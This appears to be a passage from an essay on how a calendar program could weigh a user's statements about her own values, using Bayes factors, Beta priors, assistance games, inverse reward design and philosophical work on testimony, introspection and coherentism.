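Here P(yes | V) is the probability that she says yes if V is true. The fraction is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable her answer is if V is true than if V is false. A Bayes factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If the program starts at even odds and the Bayes factor is 9, the odds become 9 to 1, and the probability it assigns to V rises from 0.50 to 0.90.

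Even if everyone who puts family first says so, a yes tells the program little when most people who put their careers first say the same, because the bottom of the fraction is then also large. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) deals with this problem in politics. In the model, an unbiased expert states the truth, an unbiased non-expert answers at random, and a biased source says whatever suits its side.

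Suppose that half the time Ana says yes because it sounds better, and that otherwise she answers correctly nine times in ten. She then says yes with probability 0.95 if V is true and 0.55 if it is false. The Bayes factor is about 1.7, so a yes raises the program's probability for V from 0.50 to 0.63. If she says no, the two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.45, and the program's probability for V drops from 0.50 to 0.10. The pressure to sound good makes her yes weaker evidence, but her no is as informative as it would be without that pressure. Young and de‐Wit's model similarly explains why people find sources more persuasive when those sources speak against their own side.

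A simpler model gives Ana the same probability *q* of answering correctly whether V is true or false. The Bayes factor for a yes is then *q*/(1 − *q*), and a program that starts at even odds ends with a belief of *q*. At *q* = 0.5 her answer to a yes-or-no question carries no information, but the same accuracy can be informative when there are more options. If Ana picked her top priority from seven equally likely ones, was right half the time and spread her errors evenly, the program's belief in her choice would rise from 14 to 50 per cent.

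The more a listener doubts a claim, the more reliable the speaker must be to persuade them. If Ana's late hours have made the program 70 per cent confident that her career comes first, it should believe her when she says otherwise only if her word is more than 70 per cent reliable. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) uses this rule to test language models. A source contradicts the model's answer and states its own probability of being right, and the model should switch only if that probability exceeds its confidence in its first answer. After training on such cases, a fairly small model required a more reliable source when it was more confident, and it relied on the source's stated reliability rather than its prestige.

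### Honesty and self-knowledge in one number

The single number *q* combines sincerity and competence. If Ana says what she believes with probability *s*, and what she believes is correct with probability *c*, then for a yes-or-no question

*q* = *sc* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)

provided that her honesty does not depend on whether she is right. The last term covers the odd case in which she is wrong about herself, lies about it and so tells the truth by accident. With *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.80, *q* is 0.77. Swapping the two figures gives 0.77 again, so a record of right and wrong answers alone cannot show whether Ana's weakness is honesty or self-knowledge.

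If *c* is 0.5, *q* is 0.5 however honest Ana is. This is awkward for Fricker's compromise, which lets a listener presume that a speaker is sincere but not that she is reliable. A program that made no assumption about whether Ana knows her own values could infer from her report what she believes they are, but not whether she is right.

### Trust before there is a record

Because *q* is unknown, the program needs a probability distribution over its possible values. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) interprets *a* and *b* as the numbers of successes and failures that the listener expects in advance. Actual results are added to these numbers, so after *k* correct reports and *m* wrong ones, Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *m*).

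Suppose one program starts with Beta(9, 1), a trusting distribution, and another with Beta(1, 1), which makes every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both give V a probability of 0.5 before Ana answers. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) gives a general formula for such cases. With even starting odds, the belief after one new report equals the average reliability.

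| Ana's checked reports so far | Belief in a new report, starting from Beta(9, 1) | Belief in a new report, starting from Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9/10 = 0.90 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 10, of which 8 correct | 17/20 = 0.85 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| 100, of which 80 correct | 89/110 ≈ 0.81 | 81/102 ≈ 0.79 |

On the first day, Ana's word moves the trusting program's probability to 0.90 and leaves the neutral program's unchanged. After a hundred checked reports, the two differ by less than 0.02. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) assumes that testimony is generally over 80 per cent reliable, and also finds that this assumption matters less as reports accumulate. All of this depends on someone being able to tell which of Ana's reports were correct, which is difficult when the reports are about her values.

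How easily new evidence shifts a starting distribution matters as well as its average. Beta(90, 10) also has an average of 0.90, but after eight correct reports out of ten it still gives 0.89, because ten real reports count for little against a hundred imaginary ones. Default trust requires only a high average, while gullibility is closer to a high average that nothing can shift, as with Quinn, who would have believed anything his friend Kevin told him.

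Eight wrong reports in a row would bring the trusting program down to 0.50, where the neutral one began. They would bring the neutral program down to 0.10, and it would then treat Ana's yes as strong evidence that the answer is no. Erik Olsson's model allows this, but Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's basic model rules it out by assuming that a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Their assumption seems better suited to values, because a woman who keeps getting her own priorities wrong is probably confused, and only an unusual kind of confusion would make her reliably wrong.

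If Ana answers yes on two occasions, her answers are weaker evidence than a yes from each of two people known to be 90 per cent reliable. For Ana's two answers, the program should compare the average of *q*² with the average of (1 − *q*)². For the trusting program these are about 0.82 and 0.02, giving odds of 45 to 1, while the two people would give 81 to 1. Ana's odds are lower because if her first answer was wrong, she is probably less reliable than the program estimated, so her second answer is more likely to be wrong too. For the neutral program both averages are one third, so its probability stays at 0.50 however often she repeats herself.

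Even this calculation assumes that each answer is a fresh attempt. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) treats reports that pass on the same observation as a single report. If Ana settled the question years ago and now just repeats her conclusion, her tenth yes adds no evidence beyond her first.

Without checked reports, a listener could judge Ana by whether she says what the listener already believes, which is how Olsson's model updates trust. If the trusting program gives V a probability of 0.20 and Ana says yes, its probability for V rises to 0.69, while its average trust in her falls from 0.90 to 0.88. If it had started at 0.50, its trust in her would not have changed, because yes and no would have been equally probable.

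Updating trust in this way seems reasonable for one report, but simulations suggest it works badly over many. According to von Sydow and colleagues, simulated agents who worked alone and used this method were about as accurate as agents whose trust never changed, and slightly less accurate when the source was very reliable. When fifty such agents exchanged messages, they sometimes split into groups with opposite beliefs, because some began to treat contrary messages as support for their own view. Agents did somewhat better with this method if they started with good background knowledge, but a new calendar program has little such knowledge about Ana.

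### What the starting point captures and what it leaves out

Much of the philosophical dispute can be expressed as a choice between the two distributions. Beta(9, 1) represents default trust, and Beta(1, 1) represents checking first. The choice matters most on the first day.

The match is not exact. A reductionist who suspends judgement about V need not think that its probability is one half. Beta(1, 1) is also not very neutral, since it treats Ana as just as likely to be wrong about herself nearly all the time as to be right nearly all the time. A reductionist with experience of other people would probably start with a higher estimate of her reliability.

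The same numbers can represent trust with different justifications. A reductionist could adopt Beta(9, 1) because she judges that her experience of people is worth about ten reports whose accuracy she had checked. Burge could adopt it without any such experience, because he thinks that everyone has a right to begin by trusting. The two would then hold the same beliefs about Ana and clear the same evenings. They would disagree only about whether a listener needs evidence to justify this starting point. Bayes' rule cannot settle that disagreement, because it specifies only how to revise a starting point, not which one to have.

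One could try to justify the initial trust in Ana by adding another layer, estimating her reliability from that of people like her. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes such a hierarchy, in which a listener has hypotheses about how reliable a source is and further hypotheses about how to assess the first ones. The top layer still needs its own starting point. The paper also warns that a listener's background beliefs can rule out good evidence and prevent the corrections that Bayesian learning should produce.

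Ordinary updating also assumes that the listener has described the source correctly. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) compares a text message asking for money from a family member with one from an acquaintance. The two requests could have the same Bayes factor as evidence that the sender needs help. But an acquaintance would rarely ask whether or not he needed money, so the recipient starts to suspect a scam. A strange enough report can therefore be a reason to doubt itself, or what epistemologists call a defeater. If Ana's account sent the message "cancel everything with my son, permanently", the program should consider whether someone else had typed it before revising its view of her values.

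### When belief is enough to act on

Suppose the program is considering a drastic step based on Ana's report, such as turning down a promotion on her behalf. She loses 9 units of whatever matters to her if the program acts on a false report, and 1 unit if it ignores a true one. If the program assigns probability *p* to the report being true, her expected loss is 9(1 − *p*) if it acts and *p* if it ignores the report. Acting has the lower expected loss only when *p* is above 0.90. In general, the threshold is the loss from acting on a false report divided by the sum of the two losses.

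A program that started from Beta(9, 1) and has found eight of Ana's ten checked reports correct assigns a probability of 0.85 to her new report being correct. Despite this high level of trust, acting on the report would have an expected loss of 1.35, against 0.85 for doing nothing. Before checking any reports, the program would have assigned 0.90, which is exactly the threshold for acting. For declining a single meeting, where the two mistakes are about equally bad, the threshold is 0.50, and both probabilities are well above it.

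Christopoulos held that higher stakes make it harder to be justified in believing a speaker. On the present account, higher stakes change what the program should do but not how probable it considers the speaker's report. The threshold that Christopoulos's theory lacked comes from how bad each possible mistake would be. Ana need not feel distrusted when the program hesitates over her promotion, since it would hesitate over anyone whose report it gave a probability of 0.85.

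The program can usually ask as well. If asking causes a loss of 0.3 units, mostly through annoyance, and settles the matter, it has the lowest expected loss whenever the program's belief is between 0.30 and about 0.97. The program should therefore ask before an irreversible step even in some cases where its belief is above the threshold for acting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar advice for a system that manages a computer network. If the system is unsure whether the operator would approve a change of route, it should explain the trade-off and request confirmation. Ana's answer to a second question is still only another report, so it will settle the matter only if the question makes her think about the particular case.

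### Assuming that people know what they want

Engineers were designing value learners to trust people's statements well before language models were used as personal assistants. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game between a human and a robot. The game starts with a random draw of a parameter θ, which determines what the human wants. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only how probable each possible value was. Both then act, and both receive the human's actual reward.

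The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot what she values. In one example, she can make two items of office supplies, while the robot can make either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52 and she considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this as a strong preference for paperclips would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that understands why she did so makes 50 of each, worth 50.

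This game explains why the human would be sincere, since she has no motive to mislead a robot that gains only when she does. But it assumes she is competent, because its rules stipulate that she knows θ. It therefore doesn't cover cases like that of Katherine, who could not tell whether she wanted a second child.

Armstrong objects that people do not know their true reward, and that it is sometimes dangerous to assume they do. He imagines an AI that asks a man what he really wants. The man answers "money" and confirms it when the AI asks whether he is sure. If the AI assumes that he knows his true reward, it has no reason to inquire further and starts maximising his money. Armstrong thinks that people have many partial pictures of the world, with clear preferences inside each, and that their true reward has to be put together from these. An AI that assumed this would ask the man about having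 money without the things that usually accompany it. For example, it might ask whether he would want a fortune if he could buy nothing with it and everyone despised him.

Armstrong accepts that the assumption is harmless in many settings. An engineer could also keep the game but assume that the human knows θ only imperfectly, which would make the human's competence another quantity to estimate. That would not fully address Armstrong's objection, because in his view there may be no fully formed θ for the human to know.

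Recent successors mostly keep the assumption. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human still knows the objective and the robot at first does not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round, but she observes each one, and the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. The paper also proves basic limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences adapt during play. Ana's preferences would adapt in this way if the program's question led her to form a ranking.

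*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the human as sending the robot a message about her choices. The message is "cheap talk" (she loses nothing by sending it), and she can expect the robot to use it for her benefit. The model allows for imperfectly rational choices and for a human who cannot identify the best course of action herself. She needs the robot because it may find something better than the status quo.

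### Treating a stated objective as evidence

A person can know what she wants and still state it badly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't score it sensibly, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive through it.

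Their alternative is to treat the written objective as evidence of what Alice wants, and to interpret it in the setting she had in mind. They assume she is more likely to write an objective if it leads to behaviour she would truly like in that setting. If the setting has no lava, an objective that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there, so what Alice wrote has a Bayes factor of 1 between them, however good she is at writing objectives.

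Ana might be thinking of client calls when she tells the program to keep her evenings free. When an invitation arrives for her son's match at seven, a literal program declines it. In the weeks she was picturing, "no work in the evenings" and "nothing in the evenings" would have produced the same calendar, so her instruction doesn't show which she meant.

The model represents trust as a number, β, that measures how good a designer Alice is. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations, the robot reasons as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour that her objective produces in the original setting. This treats trust as an amount of imaginary evidence, as the Beta distribution does.

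Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. Robots that inferred the true objective and then planned for the worst plausible one entered lava less often than literal robots. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings, although all the methods did worse when the robot first sorted the terrain into Alice's familiar categories. A robot this cautious would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expected follow-up questions to be the better remedy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later paper building on this work, still assumes that the designer implicitly knows her true reward.

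The written objective and the order to keep evenings free are both choices among things a person could have said. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, generalise this idea to demonstrations, corrections, words and switching a robot off. For each kind of feedback, the learner needs the set of options the person chose from and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. The Boltzmann formula, from economics and psychology, then expresses the assumption that the person probably chose an option whose translation serves her well.

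Ana can answer yes, which means clearing her evenings, or no, which means filling them. If the right calendar is worth one unit more to her than the wrong one, the Bayes factor of her answer is *e* raised to the power β. A β of about 2.2 corresponds to a reliability of 0.9, and a β of 0 corresponds to a reliability of 0.5. The usual ban on negative β therefore also rules out treating her yes as evidence for no.

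The learner can easily be wrong about which options a person had. Jeon and colleagues warn of this for cases where nobody has listed the options. If Ana answered in front of her mother and felt unable to say no, yes was her only option, so her answer carries no information about V.

The learner can also be wrong about the kind of mistakes people make. *Human irrationality* (2021) studied simulated people with systematic biases. A learner that modelled their errors as random sometimes did worse than one that ignored their behaviour. With the correct model of the bias, a learner could infer more from them than from a perfectly rational person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that researchers can list all the relevant biases without missing important ones. If Ana tends to say what sounds good and the program treats her errors as random, it will count her yes as several times stronger evidence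 than it is.

A report can also mix what a person values with what she believes about the listener. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) discuss this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour, and the system learns from their preferences. Someone might prefer that a self-driving car take a short road along a cliff if she thinks it drives perfectly, and a longer inland road if she doesn't. When the researchers changed what people in an experiment believed about the system's abilities, the preferences those people gave changed too. If Ana tells the program not to touch her son's appointments, she may think they are too important to delegate, or she may think the program is unreliable.

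### Obeying first

An order reports what a person wants and calls for an action, but a robot that infers people's preferences might disobey it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study when it should in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, a human who knows what she wants gives a robot a series of orders but sometimes orders the wrong action, and the robot estimates her preferences from the orders. They measure the robot's obedience by the probability that it follows an order, and its advantage by the extra reward it earns her compared with a robot that always obeys.

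If the robot has the right model of the person giving it orders, the best policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and it does better unless her orders are perfect. The robot can improve on her orders only by sometimes disobeying them. The worse her orders are, the more it can eventually gain by departing from them, although it learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of her preferences. In the long run, it follows only the orders that serve her best.

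These results depend on the robot's model. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. If the model includes irrelevant considerations, the robot obeys more than necessary but still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of including too many considerations in the model.

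They also favour a method that is not the best in theory. The robot adopts the preferences that would make her orders so far most probable, without using prior beliefs about what people want. It gives her the benefit of the doubt by following her first order whenever some possible preferences would make that order the best choice, while a robot using the theoretically best policy may refuse. The simpler robot also acts the same way if it misjudges how erratic she is, but the other robot's behaviour may change.

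The robot can therefore test its model of the person's preferences. It obeys the first ten orders whatever it thinks of them, and after each one checks whether the preferences it infers from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the model is good, those preferences nearly always would. If they often would not, the robot concludes that its model is probably missing something and continues to obey. In simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when the model was missing features, and just as well when it was not.

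The test treats early disagreement as evidence against the listener's model rather than against the speaker. Suppose Ana tells the program to accept overtime on Thursdays, although she would lose an evening at home and the work wouldn't help her get promoted. If the program considers only evenings and promotion, and assumes both are good, no ranking of the two can explain her order. It should accept the overtime and look for what it has missed, which might be the bill for her son's care.

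## What can a report about values be checked against?

A program can use Ana's record to revise its trust in her only if someone can mark her reports as right or wrong. This is easy when she says that her train leaves at ten past six. When she says that her family matters more to her than her career, the person marking the report needs something to compare it with. A listener who checks reports before believing them can't believe her at all without it.

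### Evenings as evidence

The obvious check on her statement is what she does. Let V again be the claim that she values her family above her career. Suppose going home is worth one unit more to her than staying at work if V is true, and one unit less if V is false. Under the Boltzmann formula, an evening at home then has a Bayes factor of *e* raised to the power β, where β measures how consistently she does what serves her values.

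| β | What the listener assumes about Ana | Bayes factor of an evening at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She usually does what she values more | 2.7 |
| 0 | She acts at random | 1 |
| −1 | She usually does what she values less | 0.37 |

The same evening supports V, has no bearing on it or counts against it, depending on β. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that β cannot be inferred from her evenings alone. Estimating it would also require knowing what she valued on some occasions. The program could use her own account of those values, but it would then be relying on her reports to check her reports. Otherwise it has to use an assumed value for β, which is just as much a normative assumption as believing her would be.

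Almost everyone would accept that β is above zero, but a listener also has to decide which influences on a choice count as mistakes. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong discusses anchoring, the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. He has never heard anyone argue that people value paying prices close to random numbers. He then imagines a seller who compliments some buyers and insults others, and expects the flattered buyers to pay more. If this happened in front of a worldwide audience, Armstrong would call the buyers' behaviour perfectly rational, and he places the private version somewhere between this and anchoring. In each case, something other than the product changes the price, and only a judgement about what matters to people can separate the biases from the preferences.

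Suppose Ana stays later at work when a colleague is still at his desk. If his presence affects her the way a random number can affect a buyer, those evenings are lapses and hardly count against her report of her values. If she values his company, they count against it more. Her hours are the same in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

People seldom notice making such judgements, because they mostly make the same ones. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give the example of a red-faced person shouting insults. Anyone would assume that this person is angry and not enjoying it. They suggest that programmers can build assumptions like this into a system without realising it, for instance when they correct what look like obvious errors. They also think a complete list of these assumptions would be far too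 complex to write by hand.

### Asking people which statements are true

An engineer might avoid relying on behaviour by collecting thousands of people's statements about their values, labelling each one true or misleading, and training the program to tell them apart. Armstrong objects that this amounts to asking humans again at a higher level. If Ana labels her own statements, she is testifying about her testimony, and if she can mislead others about her values, she can also mislead them about whether she was being truthful. If other people label her statements, the program is using their biases to assess hers. Hiring another group to check the labels only adds more human statements.

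Coady's circle of speakers vouching for one another has the same structure, because adding people only gives the listener more of the same kind of evidence. The traveller could confirm her directions by seeing her hotel, but nobody can see in that way whether Ana values her family more. The nearest equivalent is watching how Ana lives, which is evidence only for someone who has already assumed something about β.

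Armstrong's regress is also worse because, in his view, people's values are inconsistent and underdefined, whereas the hotel's location doesn't depend on what anyone says. Labellers may therefore partly decide what counts as Ana's values rather than discover it. Armstrong thinks their labels would not be useless as a *definition* of human values, but would probably have "some hideous edge case failures".

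The regress is less serious for honesty than for self-knowledge. Researchers who study deception often tell participants when to lie, so they can label each statement from their instructions without relying on anyone's opinion of it. They can't instruct Ana to be mistaken about what she values, so a database built this way could help a program recognise insincerity but would contain no verified examples of sincere error, which matters more here.

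Armstrong admits that his own proposal does not escape the regress. People would first pick out the emotions and personal narratives they consider important, and a system would be trained to recognise these, even if imperfectly. The system would then use these categories to interpret people's answers and ask further questions. Armstrong says that all training data consists of human answers of some sort, but that some ways of using them work better than others. He suspects that his method would give a better idea of what people consider central and what they consider a quirk. He may be right, but he reports no test.

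### Calibrating introspection

In the philosophy of mind, Alvin Goldman raised a similar difficulty, which he called the problem of calibration. Someone has to find out under what conditions an instrument works and what it can measure accurately, and Goldman asked the same about introspection. A thermometer's maker can compare it with another thermometer. A brain scan doesn't offer the same kind of check on a report of pain, because researchers can read pain from a scan only after matching scans with what people said they felt. Goldman therefore thought that people could calibrate introspection only by using it, then judging whether the results fit together and agree with other sources.

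Cognitive scientists still regularly use people's introspective reports, as Goldman notes in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, although a traditional view allows only evidence that different investigators can obtain for themselves. Careful work does not always settle how far to trust these reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which the psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel examined one set of introspective reports together. At the end, Hurlburt remained optimistic about introspection, while Schwitzgebel remained sceptical.

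Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, proposes checking introspection against ordinary abilities that depend on it. A diner who wants neither to overspend nor to go home hungry has to choose between a large pizza and a small one. She can often choose correctly by judging how hungry she feels. If she were bad at judging her hunger, she would often order badly, and she would notice. Spener argues that it is rational to credit people with introspective knowledge when doing so helps explain what they can do. People order only roughly the right amount, so they probably know whether they are very hungry or slightly hungry and little more. Spener concludes that introspection works best for judgements at this middling level of detail, such as "I have a headache" and "I like burritos".

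Someone could object that the diner just orders a medium pizza every time. Spener allows for this, and claims only that knowledge of one's hunger is sometimes the best explanation. Her check also assumes that people tend to stop eating when they have had enough, since otherwise an empty plate wouldn't show that the order was well judged. Few people would contest this assumption about how wants lead to behavior.

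In her later book *Introspection*, Spener distinguishes deliberate attention to an experience, passive awareness of it and recollection of it afterwards. She argues that these have different strengths, and that researchers must decide case by case whether a particular use of introspection is reliable. On this view, we would need to assess Ana's reports separately. "I'd like to be home by six tonight" resembles the diner's judgement, because she will know by seven whether she is glad to be there. If she regularly enjoys the evenings she plans, that is a reason to trust her reports about evenings.

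Spener's method works well for the reports people already doubt least, but it is hard to apply to a woman's report that she ranks family above career. Her ranking would have to explain some larger ability, perhaps the ability to arrange a life that suits her. She gets one attempt at that, it takes decades, and luck and money affect the result. Only she could report whether the life suited her, unless others judged it by their own idea of a good life.

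### Regret, friends and asking again

Instead of waiting decades, the program could look at Ana's regrets. If she often says on the train that she should have left earlier, this seems to confirm that her family comes first. Armstrong points out that regret is one of the main reasons people credit themselves with values that their actions failed to serve. He also distinguishes regretting how things turned out from regretting the decision itself, as in "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it". Regret about the decision is more useful to the program because it implies that Ana considers her own choice a mistake. But to rely on it, the program has to assume that her stated regret, which is another self-report, is accurate, and that she would not have regretted the alternative. If she reproaches herself for missing dinner when she stays, and for leaving work unfinished when she goes,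 her regret has a Bayes factor close to 1, so it is little evidence of which she values more.

Ana's husband and friends could give their opinion too. They have seen far more of her than the program has, and may notice things she would prefer not to. But they can only interpret what she does or repeat what she has told them. To interpret her actions, they have to assume which ones reflect her wishes. People tend to share such assumptions, so two friends may agree about her because they make the same mistake.

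Asking Ana the same question again next month tests whether her answer is stable. Stability is a sign of truth only if her values change slowly and her errors do not persist. The second condition is doubtful, because a person can hold a flattering view of herself for years. Inconsistent answers are no easier to interpret. Armstrong prefers cereal to curry on most mornings and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody thinks this is irrational. If Ana puts her family first on Sunday and her career first on Monday, she may be confused, or her priorities may depend on the day. A listener must decide that the day should make no difference before calling her answers inconsistent.

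### Scoring words against choices

Studies that compare stated preferences with choices raise the same question of which to treat as the standard. Cash and Oppenheimer found that the weights people stated on one day predicted 81.5 per cent of their choices among homes a day or two later. This figure measures how often words and choices agreed. It measures the accuracy of what people said only if their choices are the standard. A researcher who took the stated weights as the truth could use the same data to report that people chose correctly 81.5 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment likewise shows how well instructions predict a person's next choices, which measures self-knowledge only if those choices reflect what the person really wants.

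Companies also have to choose a standard. Gorman and Armstrong recount that the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict viewers' tastes, used the ratings that customers gave to DVDs. Netflix later found behaviour more useful for its business objectives, and based its recommendations on how much people watched and eventually on whether they kept subscribing. But a company can profit from an evening that its customer considers wasted, so this change does not show that ratings are a poorer guide to what viewers value.

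In a study that Gorman and Armstrong cite, researchers compared clicks on links with people's ratings. They found that users sometimes clicked more because they could not find what they wanted. A system that took clicks as the standard would have made its users search for longer. Hardly anyone would object to using the ratings to correct the clicks here, since we can safely assume that people don't value failed searches.

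Gorman and Armstrong also built a simulation that shows how badly a behavioural standard can go wrong. Every day, a system recommends one of 1,000 videos to a simulated user. Each video has five features that people may enjoy, such as its storyline, and five that exploit their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user watches the video to the end is

exp(−Δ*R*² − Δ*p*²)

where Δ*R* measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and Δ*p* how far it is from her weaknesses. A system that knew both and wanted her to finish each video succeeded about 77 per cent of the time. Another always picked the video she would like best, and she finished only about 46 per cent of those. Yet on a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else, she gained about 3 units from the videos she would like best and lost about 2.4 from the others.

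If the simulated user had told a researcher exactly what she liked, the researcher might have concluded from her viewing that she did not know her own taste. More viewing data would not have corrected this mistake, because the formula treats Δ*R* and Δ*p* identically. If the two sets of features swapped labels, the user would watch the same videos. Gorman and Armstrong know which features are preferences only because they wrote the model. The simulation therefore shows that behaviour can mislead researchers in this way, but it does not measure how often this happens.

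### Agreement among weak sources

If no single check can be trusted without an assumption, perhaps the program can rely on agreement among several. Suppose that Ana's statement, her evenings, her regrets, her husband's opinion and her answer to a reworded question all support V. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, so no belief needs independent justification. If they are right, the program could come to believe V without first trusting any of the five sources.

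The philosopher C. I. Lewis compared this to a trial in which several somewhat unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. If they were not telling the truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them all to pick the same story from so many possible ones. Lewis thought their agreement could make the story very probable if each witness had at least a little credibility to begin with. In 1985 Laurence BonJour replied that the witnesses needed no initial credibility as long as they were independent.

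The philosopher Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right if the dispute is put in standard probabilistic terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out the argument for two reports, *E*₁ and *E*₂, of a claim *A*. A report has no credibility of its own if hearing it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged:

*P*(*A* | *E*₁) = *P*(*A*), and likewise for *E*₂

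The reports are conditionally independent if, once it is settled whether *A* is true, one report makes no difference to the probability of the other:

*P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *A*) = *P*(*E*₂ | *A*), and likewise when *A* is false

A report that has no credibility on its own has a Bayes factor of 1, and if the reports are conditionally independent, the listener can multiply their factors. Since 1 × 1 = 1, worthless reports that agree are still worthless, however many there are. If each source has even modest credibility, each factor is above 1, and the product grows with every report that agrees.

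| Bayes factor of each source | Combined factor of five that agree | Belief, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.97 |

For a yes-or-no question, a factor of 1.5 means the source is right six times in ten. Lewis's requirement is therefore mild, but agreement cannot replace it.

William Roche has suggested that BonJour meant the weaker claim that a single witness leaves the listener's belief at 0.50. That can still be a change from where she started. In the earlier example with seven possible priorities, Ana's answer raised the program's belief from 1/7 to 0.50, a Bayes factor of 6. A second source of the same quality that independently agreed would raise it to 0.86. On this reading, BonJour can be right about agreement, but his witnesses have the credibility that Lewis asked for.

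### Huemer's reply

Michael Huemer published an early version of this argument against coherentism in 1997 and later decided that it failed. Huemer (2007), in *Weak bayesian coherentism*, derives a condition under which two sources that lack individual credibility can still make a claim more probable together. He explains the idea in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 paper of that name. The point of requiring independence was to exclude a witness who finds out what the other will say and copies it. Huemer argues that coherentists can exclude copying without accepting full conditional independence. They need only

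*P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁, *A*) > *P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁, not *A*)

Once one witness has asserted *A*, the other is more likely to agree if *A* is true than if it is false.

Suppose the program asks Ana's husband and her sister about V. Each says yes half the time whether V is true or false, so neither has individual credibility, meaning that one answer alone is no evidence about V. But suppose the probability that both say yes is 0.40 if V is true and 0.25 if it is false. If both say yes, the Bayes factor is 1.6, which raises the program's probability for V from 0.50 to 0.62.

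Each relative still says yes half the time, so both must also say no with probability 0.40 if V is true and 0.25 if it is false. If they agreed that Ana's family does *not* come first, this would therefore raise the probability that it does, again to 0.62. Huemer shows that his conditions always imply something of this sort, and he assumes that coherentists would not want it.

His solution is to redefine what it means for a source to lack credibility. A witness now lacks credibility if their assertion doesn't change the probability of the claim when the other witness doesn't also assert it. Suppose the probability that only the husband says yes is 0.10 whether or not V is true, and the same holds for the sister, but the probability that both say yes is 0.40 if V is true and 0.20 if it is false. Two yeses then have a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of V, and two noes count against V, as they should.

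However, a program may have the husband's answer before it has asked the sister. His total probability of saying yes is 0.50 if V is true and 0.30 if it is false, so his yes already has a Bayes factor of about 1.7. By Lewis's and Olsson's standard, he was therefore credible on his own. The same holds whenever a lone yes is equally probable either way and a joint yes is more probable if the claim is true. Adding the two probabilities gives each person's total probability of saying yes, which is higher if the claim is true, so each person's yes is evidence for it.

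Huemer shows that probability theory alone does not refute coherentism, though he still finds the view implausible. His reply is less helpful for a program meant to trust nothing at first. His original condition requires a prior reason to think that these two relatives agree more often when the truth is V, and his revised definition gives each relative some credibility before the other speaks.

*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) offers another response to the impossibility result, arguing that it does not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. This fits Lewis's thought that agreement is impressive when the witnesses could have said many other things. If Ana and her sister both mention, unprompted, the school concert that Ana missed in March and how long she was upset about it, they are probably describing something that happened. A yes-or-no question about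 Ana's priorities leaves no room for such details, and two people who answer it at random agree half the time.

### Living up to what one has said

Ana's words and actions are not independent evidence, because she usually wants her actions to match her words. Suppose her statement has a Bayes factor of 1.5, and on an ordinary Friday she is home by six with probability 0.60 if V is true and 0.40 if it is false. If the two were independent, her statement followed by a Friday when she is home by six would have a combined Bayes factor of 2.25 and raise the program's belief in V from 0.50 to 0.69.

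But she has just told her friends that family comes first, and she would be embarrassed to work late that same week. The probability of her being home might rise to 0.80 if V is true and 0.70 if it is false. Her being home on Friday then multiplies the odds of V by only 1.14, and the program should raise its probability for V from 0.60, based on her statement alone, to just 0.63. If embarrassment were certain to send her home in either case, Friday would add nothing. A program that ignored this would count Friday as an independent check on her statement, when her being home was mostly an effect of having made it.

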